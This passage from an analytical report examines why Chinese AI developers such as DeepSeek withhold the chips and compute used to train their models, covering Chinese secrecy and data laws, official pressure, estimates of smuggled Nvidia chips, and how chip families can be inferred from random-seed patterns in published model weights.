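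OpenAI was also selective in what it disclosed about Astra, but it emphasized size. It called the run its largest ever, which is useful publicity for a company that needs investors to pay for even larger ones. It gave the number of chips but not the number of hours, while DeepSeek gave both for V3.

V4 is harder to explain this way. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3, V4-Pro's estimated 6.7 million GPU-hours would have cost about $13 million. DeepSeek did not publish such a figure, though it would still have looked very cheap beside a run on 100,000 Blackwell chips and a company looking for publicity should have wanted to publish it.

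DeepSeek may have withheld the cost of training V4 because its audience had changed. By the time it released V4, it was seeking investors, and its founder reportedly blamed a lack of compute for its gap with the leading American companies. Publicizing a $13 million training run would not have helped him raise billions. But if DeepSeek's commercial interests can explain both why it published the cost of V3 and why it withheld the cost of V4, that explanation predicts very little. A stock-exchange filing would be a better test because DeepSeek would have less freedom to choose its numbers.

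### Why hide the type of chip?

Commercial secrecy explains silence about chip quantities well, but silence about chip type less so, because a rival learns little from the name of a product that anyone can look up. If DeepSeek had written that it trained V4 on H800s, competitors could not have worked out its total stock of chips, its costs or its plans.

Many developers name their chips when disclosure carries no risk, as the Hugging Face audit found. OpenAI, which is secretive about most things, named the H100, H200 and GB200 as part of its training infrastructure when it released GPT-5.2, in a statement quoted by Wccftech. It gave no quantities, as a company would if it considered the number of chips secret but the type harmless to disclose. Suppliers also like the publicity, and Huang quickly announced that OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's latest hardware.

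The same is true of location. OpenAI named its site in Texas, and the GPT-5.2 statement credited Microsoft's data centres. Chinese developers rarely give such details about their leading models, although these would help a rival no more than OpenAI's do.

DeepSeek's silence on chips looks even stranger because it is open about other matters. The V4 report gives enough technical detail to help a competitor build a similar model and to let anyone estimate the compute used in the final training run. Leaving out the GPU-hours therefore mainly hid how efficiently DeepSeek's chips ran, and leaving out the chip's name hid even less of commercial value.

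Defenders of the commercial explanation can reply that developers publish what they expect to benefit from. DeepSeek gains users, recruits and prestige by publishing its weights and detailed methods, but few people choose a model because of the chip it was trained on. A company may leave out the chip's name simply because nobody gains from including it, which would also explain Anthropic's silence.

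Contracts may also require silence. Wan and colleagues generally gave developers credit for an item if they explained that an agreement prevented them from disclosing it. A Chinese developer that rents chips from a cloud company could be under such an agreement, though it could usually mention the agreement without naming the chips.

Disclosing the type of chip can also hurt a company commercially. If a Chinese developer revealed that it had pre-trained a large model on Huawei's Ascend chips, competitors would learn that its engineers had solved a difficult problem and that it depended less on Nvidia. If it revealed that it still needed Nvidia chips, customers might wonder whether it could get enough of them to keep improving its models, and brokers would know what it had to buy. American developers have less to lose by naming Nvidia because they can order more chips. Export controls can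 therefore give a Chinese company a commercial reason to hide the type of its chips even if it bought them all lawfully.

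## The case that state secrecy and political direction keep compute hidden

The Chinese government has restricted information about AI chips before. In June 2022 the research centre CSET published "Silicon Twist", a study of how China's armed forces got American-designed AI chips. The study analysed thousands of purchasing records and described how the US government could cut off the supply. By May 2023 foreign users had lost access to several kinds of Chinese data. According to BNN Bloomberg, the Wall Street Journal reported that "Silicon Twist" was among the studies that had caught Beijing's attention. According to a notice about the suspensions, access would resume once the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, decided that publishers were reviewing their material properly.

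CSET researchers wrote in Time that the lost material included contracts, patents, conference papers, dissertations and statistics, so chips can't have been Beijing's only concern. But the episode supports a third explanation for the silence about compute, which is that Chinese officials think a list of chips could help an adversary, and companies know they think so. A developer might then keep quiet even about lawful chips when disclosing them would reveal nothing to a competitor.

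### The State Secrets Law

China's main secrecy statute, the Law on Guarding State Secrets, took its present form on 1 May 2024. It defines state secrets as matters with "a vital bearing on national security and interests" (LexisNexis translation, *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets*, 2024). An official body must have identified them through legal procedures, and only a limited number of people may know them for a given time. A chip count could fall under two of the seven categories in Article 13, secrets concerning "national economic and social development" and secrets concerning "science and technology". These categories are circular because they describe secrets as secrets about a subject, so they don't help an engineer work out whether a particular number is secret.

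The national secrecy administration, sometimes with other central bodies, sets out the details in separate lists, and the Central Military Commission does the same for military matters. Under Article 15 (Chinese text in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets*, 2024), officials publish the lists only "within the relevant scope", which presumably means to the bodies that have to apply them. Outsiders therefore can't check whether any list mentions AI chips.

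A private company can't normally classify anything itself. Central and provincial bodies can classify at all three levels of secrecy and city-level bodies at the lower two, and they can authorise other organisations to do so. If a lower body thinks a matter needs a decision from above, it must protect the information before asking. China Justice Observer's *China Updates Regulation for State Secrets Law* (2024) adds that since September 2024 every body with this authority has had to keep a list of its secret matters.

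Suppose a journalist asks an engineer at a private developer how many chips the company has. If no authorised body has classified the number, it isn't a state secret. But Article 5 obliges every enterprise and citizen to guard state secrets, and Article 53 lets the secrecy administration decide, once a leak investigation has begun, whether the information was secret and at what level. It is supposed to apply existing rules rather than create new secrets, but an engineer who has never seen the lists can't predict what it will decide.

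The engineer's position is worse if the company does classified work. Many of the law's duties apply only to "organs and units", which Article 7 defines as state bodies and organisations involved with state secrets. They must check everything for secrets before publishing it. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* concludes that the changes mainly affect government agencies and enterprises with access to state secrets. A state telecoms company that runs data centres for ministries is probably in this group. It isn't publicly known whether DeepSeek or Moonshot is, though a US official has accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military.

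WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) notes that the 2024 revision kept the law's basic definition of a state secret, and the seven categories in NPC Observer's comparison are the same as in 2010. DeepSeek named its A100s and H800s in 2024 and stopped naming its chips in 2026 under the same definition, so the definition alone can't explain the change.

### Work secrets and compiled data

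The revision did add a provision on work secrets, which are matters that organs and units produce or obtain in their duties and that would do some harm if leaked, but are not state secrets. Article 64 leaves the details to separate rules. According to the Geopolitechs newsletter article *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?*, these rules apply mainly to government agencies and related bodies, not to ordinary businesses. The Civil Servant Law of 2005 already obliged officials to keep work secrets.

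Article 64 is therefore a risk mainly for officials rather than for engineers at private companies. The ministry's national platform collects data on the capacity of individual data centres. An official who told a foreign researcher how many chips one site had could be disclosing a work secret even if nobody had classified the number. Officials publish totals for the whole country and very little about single sites, which is consistent with this risk.

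Article 36 of the state secrets law requires organs and units to protect data more strictly if the data become a state secret when combined. Baker McKenzie's *China further enhances state secrets protection* (2024) lists this among the main changes. A university's tender might name the chips in 64 servers, a local newspaper might report where a data centre is, and a chipmaker might announce a customer. Each item is harmless alone, but a researcher who collected thousands of them could map China's best computing clusters. The law doesn't specify when a combination becomes a state secret.

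An engineer who gives one company's total is less likely to cause a problem under this article than a researcher who collects totals from twenty companies. Aggregation alone can't make a figure sensitive, since China's ministry publishes the most aggregated figure of all. A compilation that still shows individual sites, owners and types of chip is more likely to be sensitive.

### Espionage and foreign investigators

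Until 1 July 2023, China's Counter-Espionage Law protected state secrets and intelligence. It now also covers "any documents, data, materials, or items related to national security interests", according to a summary by the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023), a US government agency. The agency warns that any document or data could count, because the law does not define these terms. The agency's job is to alert Americans to such risks, so it has reason to emphasise the broadest reading, but the missing definitions are a problem for anyone trying to comply.

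The law covers acts such as stealing information, buying it, or unlawfully providing it for a foreign party. An engineer who includes a chip count in a public technical report is unlikely to look like a spy, but one who gives the same number privately to a foreign analyst, especially for money, runs a much greater risk. Foreign firms that estimate chip stocks partly by talking to people in the industry should therefore find it harder to get information from them than from published papers.

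The Data Security Law is narrower. Under Article 36, nobody in China may give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval, according to the English text in China Daily's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021). Fines can reach 5 million yuan, or about $740,000 (Clifford Chance, 2021). An early draft covered only data that a foreign authority had requested, but the Chinese law firm Global Law Office (2021) notes that legislators dropped this condition, so the ban also applies to data that a company volunteers.

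The engineer could still answer a journalist, because a newspaper is not a law enforcement body. Answering BIS is riskier, because it investigates breaches of US export law. If US officials accuse a developer of using smuggled chips, the developer may need Beijing's approval to send them the purchase records that would clear it. It could need the same approval to reach a private settlement with BIS, which can help a company get off the Entity List.

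The law has not blocked every exchange. Much of the information BIS requires before it licenses H200 sales has to come from the Chinese customer, yet BIS has approved large sales. Either Beijing has allowed customers to provide the information or it does not treat licensing as law enforcement.

Beijing can also forbid cooperation with a particular investigation. The Strategist's *There’s value in supply-chain knowledge. China wants to control it*, an Australian commentary, describes a case from May 2026, when two Chinese ministries told the Chinese entities involved not to cooperate with the European Commission's investigation of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. The ministries used State Council Order 835, a new regulation against what Beijing considers improper use of foreign law. There is no public sign of a similar order about AI chips, but the ministries could issue one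 if BIS began asking Chinese data centres for their records.

### The supply-chain decree of April 2026

A companion measure, State Council Decree 834 on the security of industrial and supply chains, took effect in April 2026. Its Article 13 covers gathering information on supply chains inside China, which would include asking developers where they got their chips. Translations and summaries of it differ noticeably. The main ones are from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun (*China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*), the American law firms White & Case (*China issues new supply chain security regulations*) and Morgan Lewis (*China Enacts First Comprehensive Regulations on Industrial and Supply Chain Security*, 2026), and the Japanese trade security centre CISTEC (*中国『産業チェーン・サプライチェーンの安全に関する国務院の規定』を公布*, 2026).

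| Version | What triggers Article 13 |
|---|---|
| Zhong Lun, full translation | Collection that "violates the laws, administrative regulations, or departmental rules of China" |
| Zhong Lun, summary | Any "unauthorized" collection, under the heading of a "ban" |
| White & Case | Collection that breaks laws, regulations, rules or "relevant national provisions" |
| Morgan Lewis | Collection "in violation of relevant state provisions", which the article "prohibits" |
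| CISTEC | Collection that someone carries out unlawfully |

The translated text of Article 13 supports reading it as a reference to existing law, which would mean a researcher asking a developer about its chips only has to avoid breaking some other rule. If the article were a ban on unauthorised collection, the researcher would need permission before asking. One law firm's summary suggests such a ban, but the firm's own translation supports the reading that refers to existing law.

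The phrase "relevant national provisions" is missing from Zhong Lun's translation, and White & Case observes that Article 13 doesn't identify these provisions. If they include internal government documents, a researcher could break a rule without having access to it.

The firms also disagree about enforcement. White & Case expects officials to concentrate on activities they think undermine China's interests rather than restrict legitimate commercial checks in general. Morgan Lewis advises companies to assume that any structured collection of data on a Chinese firm's supply chain could attract scrutiny. The Strategist argues that the decree has made transparency "increasingly permission-based". That goes further than the decree's text, but it may turn out to describe how cautious people behave.

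Article 13 is directed mainly at whoever collects the information, not at the engineer who provides it. But the engineer would still have good reason to ask who wanted the number and how they would use it, particularly if the questions came from a foreign think tank whose research might lead to new export controls.

The decree could become more restrictive. Officials are to draw up a list of key sectors, and AI chips would be an obvious candidate. In April, Faegre Drinker wrote in *China Doubles Down on Anti-Foreign Sanctions Efforts* (2026) that the list would probably bring new limits on collecting data in those sectors and sending it abroad.

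### Deterrence without a written rule

None of these four measures mentions AI chips or computing power. No public Chinese rule is known to make a company's stock of chips a secret, but one of the unpublished lists might.

Vague rules can keep people quiet. An engineer who wants to include a chip count in a paper can't look up whether it is allowed, so the sensible thing is to ask the company's lawyers, who can't look it up either and may ask a regulator. An official who approves the number will be responsible if a superior later objects, but is unlikely to suffer if the company leaves it out. Under Article 58 of the State Secrets Law, officials can face discipline both for failing to classify something and for classifying it wrongly, if the consequences are serious. But a leak is much easier to notice than an unnecessary omission. Everyone therefore has a reason to say no, and the decision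 may leave no written order for outsiders to find.

This argument could apply to almost anything a developer publishes. V4's architecture, its training methods and DeepSeek's tests on Huawei chips are all "science and technology", but DeepSeek described them at length. If legal uncertainty were enough to silence its engineers, DeepSeek would not have published most of the report. The secrecy explanation therefore requires some reason to think that officials care about chips in particular.

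### Official pressure over chip purchases

In the summer of 2025, the CAC and other agencies summoned Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and several smaller companies to explain their purchases of Nvidia's H20, according to *China Cautions Tech Firms Over Nvidia H20 AI Chip Purchases*, a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle. The officials asked why the companies needed Nvidia chips when they could buy Chinese ones, and raised concerns about information risks.

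That September the regulator told companies including Alibaba to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and to cancel their orders. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands. The people who described the instruction in Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) asked for anonymity because the decision was not public. In January 2026 Beijing reportedly asked some companies to halt H200 orders as well, according to RTÉ's *China asks some tech firms to halt Nvidia orders*.

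These reports describe limits on what chips companies may buy, but none mentions an instruction about what companies may disclose, which would be the most direct evidence for this explanation. Still, the pressure to buy Chinese chips gives companies a reason to be discreet. A company that published its stock of Nvidia chips might prompt officials to ask again why it needed them. It might also reveal a government decision that officials had kept private. If ByteDance announced each delivery of H200s, readers could work out how strictly Beijing was applying its import limits.

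### Travel limits on AI staff

Beijing has more direct power over the engineers. In March 2025 it reportedly advised AI executives not to travel to the United States, for fear of data leaks, technology theft and poaching, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that by May 2026, leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before going abroad.

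In September officials extended the rule to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, who now need approval even for short trips, according to a Bloomberg report recounted in *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026). The government had previously applied such limits mostly to managers of state companies, researchers in sensitive fields and some leading academics. It has not banned all travel, and it isn't clear whether the families of everyone on the list face the same rule.

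The State Secrets Law requires similar travel approval for people in posts that involve state secrets, so officials may be treating some private engineers similarly to people in those posts. An engineer who needs an official's approval to attend a conference or go on a family holiday has a strong reason not to annoy that official. Publishing a chip count could therefore be risky for that engineer even if it were legal.

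The government has also given itself a stronger legal basis for exit bans. Since 15 September 2026, officials have been able to stop citizens from leaving the country if they have broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security, according to 黃. Publishing a chip count is not obviously an export of technology, so a sentence in a paper probably wouldn't be enough to trigger a ban. Officials have also discussed making it a national security offence to leak a company's AI technology, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026). They may never adopt the idea, and it could apply only to future models.

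The travel limits may have had little to do with chip disclosure, since officials also want to stop people and companies from leaving. Their worries grew after Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI company, for $2 billion, a deal that Beijing later ordered Meta to undo, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). Nearly everything known about the limits comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. Still, the limits show that the state now treats some employees of private AI companies as strategic assets, which makes it more plausible that the state is interested in what they disclose.

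### Self-reliance as a motive

Beijing has a political reason to keep foreign chips out of sight. It wants to show that China can build AI without American technology, but it has also let companies buy Nvidia chips when Chinese suppliers could not meet demand. Lennart Heim of the think tank RAND thought in August 2025 that Beijing was using "regulatory uncertainty to create a captive market" for Huawei while still allowing H20 purchases to meet actual needs, according to a Bloomberg article in Advisor Perspectives (2025). This policy is easier to maintain if companies don't publicize their Nvidia purchases. A developer that credited its best model to 20,000 H200s would embarrass the officials who had just allowed it to buy them.

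Chinese chips get very different treatment. When SenseTime released its SenseNova Loop-9B model on 17 November 2026, more than ten Chinese chipmakers had already adapted their hardware to run it from the first day. In the state-run Global Times article *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*, Chen (2026) names seven of the platforms, including Huawei's Ascend, Cambricon and Moore Threads, and links the first-day support to the new US limits on renting chips abroad.

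Running a model is much easier than training one. If the model has nine billion parameters, as its name suggests, they would take up about 18 gigabytes at 16 bits each and fit on a single AI chip. The list of seven platforms is therefore no evidence of which chips SenseTime used for training. An account of self-reliance can be accurate about running models and still mislead readers about how companies trained them.

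If this motive matters, we would expect developers to name Chinese chips and leave out American ones. Meituan and Zhipu disclosed training on Chinese chips, while DeepSeek advertised its work on Huawei chips but not the chip it used to pre-train V4. But fear of US sanctions would produce much the same pattern, because naming a Chinese chip usually carries less risk under US law than naming an American one. Companies may well have both motives.

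### Beijing's justification

Chinese officials present secrecy as a defence against theft. When the government issued detailed rules under the State Secrets Law in July 2024, officials from the Ministry of Justice and the national secrecy administration argued that the risks of leaks and theft had become more varied and harder to detect as secrets moved onto computer networks, according to China Daily's *New regulations to help protect State secrets* (2024). In a statement translated by Zhong Lun, a Ministry of Justice official defended Decree 834 by saying that other countries had passed laws to protect their supply chains and that China had no specialised law of its own. According to Xinhua's *China issues regulations on industrial, supply chain security* (2026), the decree's official aims are to prevent risks and make supply chains more resilient.

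These officials' argument applies quite well to AI chips, though they were not talking about them. The United States uses information about Chinese purchases to decide what to restrict next, and "Silicon Twist" offered advice on how to do it. Biden administration officials estimated that losing the H20 would make it three to six times as expensive for Chinese companies to run advanced models, according to Advisor Perspectives. If Washington knew that a company spent 1 billion yuan a year running its models on H20s, it could predict that a ban would cost the company another 2 to 5 billion yuan a year. Without that number, it would have to guess the damage.

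Secrecy also has drawbacks for China. CNAS's *Chinese Data Restrictions Undermine US-China Stability* (2023) argues that cutting off data makes both countries less safe by increasing the risk of miscalculation. Research by CNAS, a Washington think tank, had reportedly helped provoke the restrictions, so CNAS was also defending its own access. But the argument doesn't depend on that interest, because a government that can't see its rival's chips may overestimate how many there are.

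### What China allows into the open

A general policy of hiding computing power would be hard to reconcile with what China publishes. The ministry announces national capacity several times a year, public tenders can specify chip models and quantities, and Meituan was free to describe a very large domestic cluster. Even the records about the armed forces that CSET collected for "Silicon Twist" were open to foreign researchers at the time. If there is a policy, it must cover something narrower, such as foreign chips or the details of individual sites.

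Private developers also went on naming Nvidia chips for years after most of these laws took effect:

| Date | Law or official pressure | What developers disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Data Security Law takes effect | |
| July 2023 | Wider Counter-Espionage Law takes effect | |
| May 2024 | Revised State Secrets Law takes effect | |
| August 2024 | | DeepSeek describes its 10,000 A100s |
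| December 2024 | | DeepSeek reports training V3 on 2,048 H800s |
| September 2025 | Regulator tells companies to cancel RTX Pro 6000D orders | DeepSeek reports training R1 on 512 H800s |
| Early 2026 | AI staff at private companies begin to need approval for travel | |
| 7 April 2026 | Decree 834 takes effect | |
| 24 April 2026 | | DeepSeek releases V4 without naming its pre-training chip |

DeepSeek published the R1 figures in the same month that the regulator was telling companies to cancel Nvidia orders, and there is no public sign that officials punished the company. The H800s were old chips that DeepSeek could have bought before the campaign began, so naming them may have bothered Beijing less than naming new ones.

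The main changes on the Chinese side between the R1 disclosure and the release of V4 were the travel limits and Decree 834. The decree is unlikely to explain DeepSeek's silence, because it came out only 17 days before V4 and its Article 13 does not deal with what companies publish about themselves. The travel limits are a more likely explanation, because they gave officials power over the people who wrote the V4 report. But US officials began accusing DeepSeek of using Blackwell chips during the same months, and that would have been reason enough to leave the chip out of the report.

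## Estimating hidden holdings from trade records and model weights

Court cases, press investigations and customs data give a rough idea of how many restricted chips have entered China, but they seldom connect a chip with a particular model. A Chinese model's published weights can show which family of chips the developer started it on, even if the developer never names its chips. They don't show how many chips the developer has or where they are.

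The most detailed estimate of smuggling is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch estimated that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with 90 per cent confidence that the figure was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. This covers only chips that physically entered China in breach of US controls, not chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Epoch's figures imply that China had also acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by importing chips lawfully or making its own. Smuggled chips would then be about a third of the 1.9 million total. Their share would be less than a fifth at the low end of Epoch's range and more than half at the high end.

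China's official count of 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025 is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s, which suggests that Epoch's total is about the right size. But the official figure is roughly halfway between Epoch's totals with and without smuggled chips, and nobody outside the government knows whether it includes smuggled chips.

### Known cases of diversion

A smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain abroad and then reach a buyer in China. Epoch therefore estimated smuggling in two ways, from known cases of diversion and from the resale market inside China.

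To estimate diversion, Epoch listed the cases that prosecutors or journalists had alleged for 2024 and 2025. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The cases of the American server maker Supermicro and the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed account for nearly 90 per cent of that computing power. The rest range from a college student with six A100s to Aperia, a Singapore cloud company allegedly involved in diverting about 10,000 H100s. Its chief executive has pleaded not guilty.

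Epoch first reduced the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It assumed that between half and all of the Supermicro servers arrived, and between none and all of the 50,000 chips in the Megaspeed case. It also subtracted about 20 per cent for reporting errors. At the middle of each range, these adjustments reduce the total from 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 150,000.

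It then increased the total to allow for diversion that nobody has detected. Epoch's central assumption is that investigators and journalists have found about 25 per cent of it, but it considered anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. A simple division shows how much depends on this assumption:

| Share of diversion detected | Total if every alleged chip arrived | Total after the reductions |
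|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 350,000 | 190,000 |
| 25 per cent | 1.1 million | 600,000 |
| 10 per cent | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |

Epoch's simulation drew thousands of random values for each uncertain number and produced a median of 530,000, with a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The last column of the table comes close to these results, so the detection rate explains most of the uncertainty.

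There is little evidence for any particular detection rate. Epoch relied partly on comparisons with tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It argues that the rate should be higher than for some other illegal trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. A note in the report gives the top of the range as 60 per cent instead of 80, which would raise the lowest total in the table from 190,000 to 250,000.

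A single rate may also be the wrong approach. If two schemes account for most of the known smuggling, the total depends heavily on whether a third of that size has escaped notice, while a hundred undetected students with six chips each would barely change it.

### Sales inside China

The resale estimate doesn't depend on the detection rate, but it requires other guesses. Brokers can advertise restricted chips openly in China, so reporters can contact them. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25. The next month the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11. One seller described an order for 2,000 chips.

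Epoch multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. In the middle of those ranges, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 a year. Epoch also assumed that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the total to about 146,000.

For 2025, it allowed for some much larger sellers. The Financial Times had reported that more than $1 billion of smuggled chips were sold between April and July that year, when Nvidia could not sell the H20 to China. One seller reportedly handled $400 million. Over the two years, the resale estimate comes to about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

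Counting sellers can overstate the number of chips. Two brokers may advertise the same server, one may sell it to the other, or a shop may claim to have stock it does not yet have. Some chips also leave China again. In November 2026, *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* by WireScreen, a firm that tracks Chinese companies, identified several Chinese companies that claimed to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia. But a survey of shops would miss a large developer that quietly arranges its own supply.

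### Combining the estimates

Epoch combined the two estimates by averaging their simulated results, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because the indictments contain specific quantities. Averaging also narrowed the range, and the combined lower limit of 290,000 is higher than that of either estimate.

That would be reasonable if the two estimates rested on separate evidence, but they overlap. Five of the cases appear in both, and some of the servers the Financial Times found on sale may be the same ones that Supermicro employees allegedly diverted. The range should therefore probably be wider than the one Epoch gives, especially at the low end.

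Two earlier estimates came out lower. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the think tank CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk started from their figure and added an estimate for 2025. Epoch reran or combined the earlier figures so that it could compare them with its own:

| Period and source | Chips | H100-equivalents |
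|---|---|---|
| 2024, CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 |
| 2024, Epoch | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025, ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| 2025, Epoch | 280,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years, CNAS and ChinaTalk | 378,000 | 452,000 |
| Both years, Epoch | 466,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch's total for both years is 23 per cent higher in chips but 47 per cent higher in computing power, because Epoch assumed that smugglers brought in better chips. For 2024, it put the share of Hopper chips at about 83 per cent, against 67 per cent in the CNAS estimate, which included more of the older A100s. For 2025, it assumed that about half the chips were Blackwells. A Financial Times report supports that assumption, describing the B200, a Blackwell chip, as widely available in China and the most sought-after chip on the market there.

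The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch took its resale-market method, including some of the numbers, from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical broker sells, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

### Supermicro and Megaspeed

US authorities arrested a co-founder of Supermicro and two colleagues on 19 March 2026, according to *AI Chip Smuggling*, a briefing by the British think tank BISI. Prosecutors allege that they conspired to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China in 2024 and 2025. The servers were worth $2.5 billion, which Epoch converts to about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents.

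How much of this reached China is less certain. Prosecutors allege in the indictment that $510 million worth of servers went to China in April and May 2025, and they also say that "most" of the servers went there. If only the $510 million worth arrived, the case accounts for about 29,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of the total.

We can check the allegation against electricity needs without relying on witnesses. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that the buyer was a Bangkok company called OBON, and that servers worth $2.5 billion would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. A little-known company would have needed a large part of that capacity to run the servers there, so it is hard to believe that most of them stayed.

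The evidence against Megaspeed is weaker. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It rented computing power in South-East Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Such rentals were generally lawful at the time. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 chips and could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia told officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them later said that they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

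Nvidia has since said it visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it hasn't said how many were in them. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "counted every one". Megaspeed has categorically denied smuggling chips.

Epoch published its estimate before Nvidia claimed to have found the chips. If the claim is true, removing Megaspeed from the list of cases lowers the rough diversion estimate from 600,000 H100-equivalents to about 430,000.

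However, Grunewald cites a newer allegation, reported in The Information, that the same executive helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion, which moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. The report relies on two people who know her, and it is unclear how many of these chips Megaspeed had bought.

Epoch had already assumed that most smuggling was undetected, so it would be wrong simply to add 240,000 chips to its total. If the new allegation is accurate, some of that undetected smuggling has now come to light, and the detection rate is higher than 25 per cent.

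Lawful sales have so far been small by comparison. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 licensed H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026. That is fewer than the number of chips Nvidia initially failed to find at Megaspeed.

### Customs data

When a server crosses a border, both countries should record it, so comparing their records can reveal shipments that only one country counted. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

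At the roughly $34,000 per chip that Megaspeed paid, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 94,000 chips. Chinese customs data can include smuggled goods because China does not enforce US export controls. An importer could declare a server honestly on arrival even if somebody had hidden its destination when it left Malaysia.

There are also innocent reasons for such a gap. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are going next. If a server is made in Malaysia and sold to China through Singapore, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. The data also don't show how many of the servers contained AI chips. The gap is large enough to support other evidence of smuggling through Malaysia, but it doesn't prove much on its own.

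One-sided trade figures are harder still to interpret. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion worth of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, compared with $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. Some of these systems could have gone on to China, but companies were also building large data centres in Malaysia and had reason to stock up before the AI Diffusion Rule, then due to take effect in May.

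Malaysia has since tightened its own rules. From July 2025, exporters of advanced US AI chips needed a permit and had to give 30 days' notice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025). In October 2026, Malaysia intercepted servers worth $12.2 million in transit between two Asian countries, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The shipment held perhaps 200 to 400 chips. Seizures of that size confirm that people try to move servers illegally, but they are little help in estimating how many are smuggled overall.

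### University tenders and financing documents

Chinese purchasing records can identify the buyer, which trade data can't. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reported on 19 November that universities on US blacklists had acquired Nvidia chips. WireScreen also reports that Tsinghua University and others with close ties to China's defence sector have obtained restricted chips, and that Chinese companies openly advertise them in product catalogues.

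These findings are useful because they don't depend on unnamed officials. They also show that blacklisting has not stopped some institutions from buying Nvidia chips. But a tender is only a request to buy, so investigators would need a contract or delivery record to show that the chips arrived. They would also need the date and chip model to determine whether the sale broke US rules.

Private developers rarely issue tenders, but the companies that rent them servers sometimes borrow money and have to describe the collateral. According to Grunewald, the documents that link Moonshot to B300 servers in China are financing filings. They list the servers as the property of a drone distributor that bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are accurate, they show that the recorded owner of a server can be far removed from the company that trains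 models on it.

### How published weights can identify a chip

In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, published evidence from the public weights of Chinese models, which he and his colleagues had searched for traces of the training hardware.

Before training, a developer fills the model with random-looking numbers, which training then adjusts. A program calculates them from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence on the same system. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) explains how the chip affects the sequence.

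A GPU creates billions of starting values quickly by dividing the job among many parallel workers, called threads. Each thread has its own fixed list of numbers and places them at regular intervals. On a very small chip with four threads, the second thread would fill positions 2, 6, 10 and so on. On a chip with five threads, it would put the same numbers in positions 2, 7, 12 and so on. The first four positions are the same on both chips, but the order differs after that.

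For a large model, PyTorch, the software that DePue examined, uses 2,048 threads for each of the chip's processor cores. Different Nvidia chips have different numbers of cores:

| Chip | Processor cores | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (SXM version), H800, H200 | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

Someone who knows the seed and can see the starting values can work out the number of threads from their order, and therefore the family of chips. Training makes this harder because it changes the weights. A few hardly change, such as those for tokens that never occurred in the training text. Most of the others keep only a faint statistical relationship with their starting values, but across a model's billions of weights that relationship becomes clear.

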